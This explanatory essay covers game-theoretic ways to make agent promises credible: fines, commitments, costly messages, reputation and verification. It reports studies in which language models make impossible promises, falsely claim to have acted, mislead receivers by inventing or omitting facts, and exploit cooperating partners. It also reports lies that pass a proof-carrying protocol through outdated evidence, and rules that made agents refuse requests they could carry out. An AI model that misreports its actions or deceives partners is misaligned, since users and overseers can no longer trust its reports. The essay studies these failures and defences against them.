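Two agents may agree on what a promise means and still fail because the speaker cannot keep it. *Empty Commitments* studies promises about what an agent will do after its current reply. For example, a chatbot might say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it cannot run again until the user writes.

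The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, including reminders, callbacks and requests to remember something. They tested four small open-weight models in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to refer cases to human staff.

With no tools and no explanation of their limits, the models failed in 45.9 percent of responses. They made an impossible promise in 37.2 percent and falsely reported that they had already acted in 8.7 percent. Giving them a scheduler reduced the failure rate to 14.8 percent. Even with the right tool, they sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

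Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of responses. The rate was low mostly because the model explained that it couldn't help. The same model judged all the responses, including its own. Comparison with human labels suggests that it judged the small models too strictly, but the researchers calculate that the small models' true failure rate was still at least 31.5 percent. About half the requests came from templates, which produced more failures than real requests did.

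These promises were to users, but the same problem could arise between agents. Suppose an agent choosing between QUERY and LOCAL promises to query a database that it has no permission to access. Its partner queries alone and does worse than if both had chosen LOCAL, the same result it would get with a planted liar. The tests for believable messages don't detect this problem because they check only what the speaker wants to do, not whether it can do it.

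A developer knows an agent's tools and permissions in advance, but not its intentions. The study tested three ways of using this knowledge. Stating the agent's limits in the prompt lowered the failure rate from 45.9 to 25 percent for agents without tools but made no difference for agents with a scheduler. Adding explicit rules about what to promise lowered the rate without tools to about 5 percent, but agents with a scheduler refused more requests that they could have carried out. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones lowered the rate to about 3 percent and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Rewriting a reply removes the false promise but does not set the reminder.

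## What can be added when talk is not enough

Clear wording helps a listener understand a promise, but a speaker in Aumann's game can still gain by making a false one. Four additions to cheap talk can help: penalties or binding commitments, a deduction from the speaker's payoff for sending a message, a record of past behavior, and a way to check claims. Each changes either the payoffs or what the players know.

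### Fines for broken announcements

Suppose a referee fines any hunter who announces stag and then hunts hare. Call the fine *f*. A speaker who has decided on hare gets 8 − *f* by saying "stag" if the listener believes it, and 7 by saying "hare." The lie pays only if

8 − *f* > 7, or *f* < 1.

If the fine for breaking a promise is above 1, a speaker who plans to hunt hare does better to say so, and a speaker who keeps their promises is never fined. Saying "stag" therefore shows that the speaker intends to hunt stag, which Aumann argued cheap talk could not show.

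A slightly smaller fine *f* is enough to deter lying by a speaker who hasn't yet decided what to hunt. Suppose again that the word "stag" gets the listener to hunt stag with probability *q*, and that the listener otherwise hunts hare. A speaker who promises stag but hunts hare earns 7 + *q* − *f* on average. This beats the 7 from honestly announcing hare only if *q* is above *f*, and it beats the 9*q* from keeping the promise only if *q* is below (7 − *f*)/8. When the fine is 7/9 or more, no value of *q* meets both conditions, so lying is never the best plan.

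Larger fines also make it easier for speakers to keep their word when they doubt their partner.

| Fine | Can a false "stag" pay? | Confidence in the partner that a hunter needs after saying "stag" |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Yes | 7/8 |
| **1** | No | 3/4 |
| **3** | No | 1/2 |
| **7** | No | None |

If the penalty for breaking a promise to hunt stag is above 7, the promise is in effect binding, because the speaker does better to hunt stag even if the partner is certain to hunt hare. If the penalty is between 1 and 7, the promise is believable, but neither hunter has to make it, so both may still say "hare" and hunt hare without penalty.

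Players' ability to stay uncommitted matters more in games where they have a reason to free-ride. In the diner's dilemma, a diner gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish, so a fine above 3.8 for breaking a promise to order the cheap one would make the promise worth keeping. But a diner can avoid the fine by announcing the expensive dish and ordering it.

Fines can also penalize agents that announced their plans sincerely. In the weakest-link game, an agent may sincerely announce an effort of 5 and then hear another announce 2. It then gains 6 by cutting its own effort to 2. If the fine is smaller than 6, the agent will still cut its effort and will have to pay the fine. An agent that foresees this may announce a low effort from the start.

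Shi and colleagues propose testing language models with penalties for broken announcements. A fine could make every announcement true and still leave a group at low effort, because everyone could honestly announce low effort. As Llama agents became more truthful in the weakest-link game, their average payoff rose only from 2.08 to 2.65 out of a possible 5.

An oath may make people feel bound even without a fine. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players, before they exchanged messages, to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth. Coordination increased by nearly 50 percent, messages became significantly more truthful, and receivers trusted them more. An oath is very easy to add, but it relies on a reluctance to break one's word.

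### Commitments that others can see

Nobody gains from a false promise in the weakest-link game, but players hold back because they doubt one another. A visible commitment can remove that doubt.

Suppose the five players publicly lock in their efforts one at a time. The last player does best to match the lowest effort so far. The fourth player can foresee this and does best to do the same, as do the third and second by the same reasoning. A first player who locks in 5 can therefore expect everyone to give 5, and no other choice gives the first player as high a payoff. Players who reason this way reach the best of the game's six equilibria.

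The first player still takes a risk, since one careless successor could turn a payoff of 5 into a loss of 10. Gradual commitment reduces this risk because players can back out early with little loss, and they see how far the others have committed before their own commitments become firm.

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) tested a scheme of this kind on people playing the weakest-link game. Players communicated while committing step by step to what they said. In theory, adding this scheme to the game leaves only the efficient outcome. In the experiment, it significantly increased payoffs and produced higher efficiency than several forms of non-binding talk.

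Software can also enforce conditional commitments. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyzes contracts that commit each player to respond to the others' choices in a specified way. In a weakest-link game, the natural commitment is to match the lowest effort among the others, so that a player never wastes effort. If everyone makes this commitment, any effort level shared by all players satisfies it, so the contract also needs a rule for choosing one, such as the highest.

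The paper proves that in especially risky weakest-link games, matching is at least as good as any other commitment, provided the other players never respond to higher efforts by lowering their own. A game is especially risky if a player who gives the maximum loses money even when the lowest effort is only one step below it. The game that Shi and colleagues used is less risky, because a player who gives 5 when the lowest effort is 4 still earns 2.

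### Paying to speak

Players can prove more with a message they pay to send than with a free one. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) studied this in a stag hunt with the payoffs of Manchester's Game I, where players earn 1000 each if both hunt stag, and a player who hunts hare always earns 800. Before acting, both players chose at the same time whether to send a message, which cost money in some sessions.

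Suppose a message costs 100 and both players expect to hunt hare, but one of them unexpectedly pays to say "stag." If that player still planned to hunt hare, the message would waste 100. Paying makes sense only for someone who hopes to hunt stag together and end up with 900. The partner can work this out and should hunt stag. Economists call this inference forward induction.

For the same reason, staying silent can also signal that a player will hunt stag. If both players expect to pay and then hunt stag, each expects 900. A player who stays silent instead must be hoping for more than 900, and the only way to get it is to hunt stag without paying. The only equilibrium without randomizing that survives this reasoning is the one where nobody pays and both hunt stag. The argument requires a cost below 200, because a more expensive message would leave its sender with less than 800 even if it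 worked.

The results fit this prediction. When messages were free, players used them regularly and coordinated well. A small cost greatly reduced their use, but players could still reach the efficient outcome about as often. From the first rounds, their most common behavior was to send nothing and hunt stag. When messages cost too much to be worth sending, players also stayed silent but mostly hunted hare. Blume and colleagues conclude that the option to communicate can be as valuable as communication itself.

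In Aumann's game, the price would have to be higher relative to the payoffs. A hare hunter who deceives the partner gains 1, and a speaker who gets both players to hunt stag gains 2, so only a price between 1 and 2 would deter the deceiver but not the other speaker. A fine for deception above 1 would also deter only the deceiver, and honest speakers wouldn't have to pay it.

Charging for messages also gives each player a reason to let others send them. If one message is enough, the sender ends up with 900 and the other player with 1000. Each may wait for the other, and if they then take silence as a bad sign, both hunt hare. This caused few problems in the two-player experiment, but Blume and colleagues describe worse results in larger groups. In a 2011 study by Fehr, people rarely voted to pay for communication before two groups of three merged, and the merged groups failed to coordinate.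 Kriss, Blume and Weber found a similar problem with optional costly messages in weakest-link games.

### Repetition and reputation

The prospect of future rounds can discourage agents from exploiting their partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The main games were social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. Sustaining cooperation in these games is harder than choosing among equilibria that everyone ranks alike. *CoopEval* also included a stag hunt for comparison.

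In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. After each round, there is an 80 percent chance of another, so four more rounds follow on average. A player who defects gains 1 immediately. If the partner responds by defecting from then on, the first defector loses 1 in each later round, or 4 in total on average.

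That threat depends on meeting the same partner again. In the reputation conditions, partners changed every round, but agents could see each new partner's recent history. One version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

Two other conditions gave agents stronger tools. In one, agents could delegate their choice to a mediator, which is a program with published rules. In the other, they could sign a contract that made payments depend on their actions. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

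| Addition | Social dilemmas (0 = everyone defects, 1 = everyone cooperates) | Stag hunt, average payoff (best possible is 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 0.59 | 4.79 |
| **Changing partners, partner's history visible** | 0.32 | 4.96 |
| **Changing partners, longer chain of histories visible** | 0.23 | 4.89 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 4.71 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 4.33 |

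Repetition lost about half its effect in the social dilemmas when partners varied, but in the stag hunt, agents with changing partners did at least as well as those with fixed partners. This is probably because a record of past play is simpler to use in a stag hunt. An agent that sees that its partner has hunted stag can expect stag again, and its own best reply is stag. In a social dilemma, an agent that sees that its partner has cooperated has a reason to exploit it, unless the agent fears for its own reputation. In those games, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

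Contracts were the most effective addition in the dilemmas but the least effective in the stag hunt, because the weaker models struggled with them. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged about 3.5 in the stag hunt, close to their results with no addition. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

A mediator suits Aumann's game particularly well. Suppose it hunts stag for both players if both delegate, and hunts hare for a player who delegates alone. A hunter who delegates gets 9 if the partner also delegates, and otherwise the same payoff as hunting hare. Delegating is therefore never worse than hunting hare, and it never leaves a hunter pursuing a stag alone. But both hunters must trust the mediator to follow its rules.

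The researchers also simulated users who kept switching to the models that earned more. With nothing added, the cooperation score in the social dilemmas fell to 0.02, while the average payoff in the stag hunt rose to 5. With repetition, the dilemma score rose to 0.99. Competition among models may therefore solve some stag hunts without help, though it makes unaided cooperation in social dilemmas even rarer.

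None of these conditions included cheap talk, so agents earned reputations for their actions, not for keeping their word. Agents can earn a reputation for keeping their word without cooperating. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents in the diner's dilemma, the agents' average trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5 over the first four rounds, as they began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. They ordered it throughout and earned 2.00 each, the same as when they were lying.

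### Checking what a message claims

Some talk fails because the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. In Baliga and Morris's investment game with a spillover of +1, a firm with high costs gains by claiming low ones, so neither firm invests. If the second firm could reliably check that the first had low costs, both could invest and earn 11 each. Since the first firm has low costs with probability 4/5, the check would be worth up to 8.8 to the second firm. That assumes they would then choose the better equilibrium, which would still require each to trust the other to invest, as in Aumann's game.

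A listener can often check only part of a message. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied this in *Verification Required* with a game called MixTalk. One language model knows private facts about a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car and writes a message about them. Another model reads the message, spends a limited budget on checks, and estimates the facts. Each explicit claim reduces the sender's payoff, and the payoff falls further if a fully reliable check contradicts the claim.

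In tournaments among five models, senders changed tactics according to what the receiver could verify. They invented checkable facts, exaggerated uncheckable ones, or left facts out. In one insurance example, the sender omitted the patient's risk factors, and the receiver wrongly inferred that the case was more severe. Models that were good senders were often weaker as receivers. Adding advice drawn from earlier tournament games to the receivers' prompts made them harder to mislead.

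Fines must also be larger when checking is so expensive that some broken promises go undetected. If a referee discovers only one broken promise in ten, the fine in Aumann's game must exceed 10 to remove the average gain of 1.

Software can make some facts easy to check. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) introduced Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which claims such as "the tests passed" come with evidence. A separate service, the signer, records each agent's tool calls in a log that the agent cannot alter. The agent attaches signed records to its message. The receiver then classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts the agent's own report of what it did as proof.

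Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. Receivers rejected 626 of the lies, flagged 76 as unproven, and accepted 10. Under plain Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents, they accepted all 712. Checking a message took about a millisecond. Setting up a signer that everyone trusts is harder, because the guarantees fail if someone compromises it.

All ten accepted lies used outdated evidence. The tests had passed, but the code had since changed and they now failed. A record can show that something was true without showing that it still is. A sender can also leave out unfavorable records.

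An intention is even harder to verify, because there is nothing to record until the agent acts. Ghosh states that the protocol does not make an agent's intentions trustworthy. The message "I will hunt stag" is therefore still cheap talk, even if it has a valid signature.

One way around this is for the speaker to make an irreversible choice first and prove it to the listener. Charness's speakers often lied about choices they had already made, but a listener who saw proof of stag would hunt stag too. The speaker would then get 9 by choosing stag and 7 by choosing hare, so stag would be the better choice.

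### Matching the addition to the failure

The right addition depends on why the listener has reason to doubt the message.

| Why talk fails | Addition that fits | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **A player who takes the safe action gains from a false promise** | A fine larger than the gain: above 1 in Aumann's game, above 0.15 in the choice between QUERY and LOCAL | Someone who sees both the promise and the action |
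| **Nobody gains from lying, but players doubt one another** | Visible or gradual commitments, or a mediator | A way to make choices hard to reverse |
| **Partners are strangers with settled habits** | A record of past actions | Stable identities |
| **The speaker has private costs or may lack permission to act** | Checks on those facts | Trustworthy records |
| **Breaking a promise pays more than keeping it** | Contracts, or repetition with the same partner | Enforcement, or a likely future together |

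Charging agents to speak is harder to recommend. A charge can make a message more convincing, but it also discourages agents from speaking, and the evidence from larger groups is poor.

Saboteurs are harder to deal with, because a fine deters only an agent that tries to avoid fines, and a record of past behavior exposes a saboteur only after it first breaks a promise. Excluding the saboteur, or designing the task so that it can succeed without every agent's cooperation, addresses the problem more directly.

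Misunderstandings also need a different remedy. If two hunters promise to meet at "the old oak" but each has a different tree in mind, a referee may fine one of them for breaking a promise that both tried to keep.
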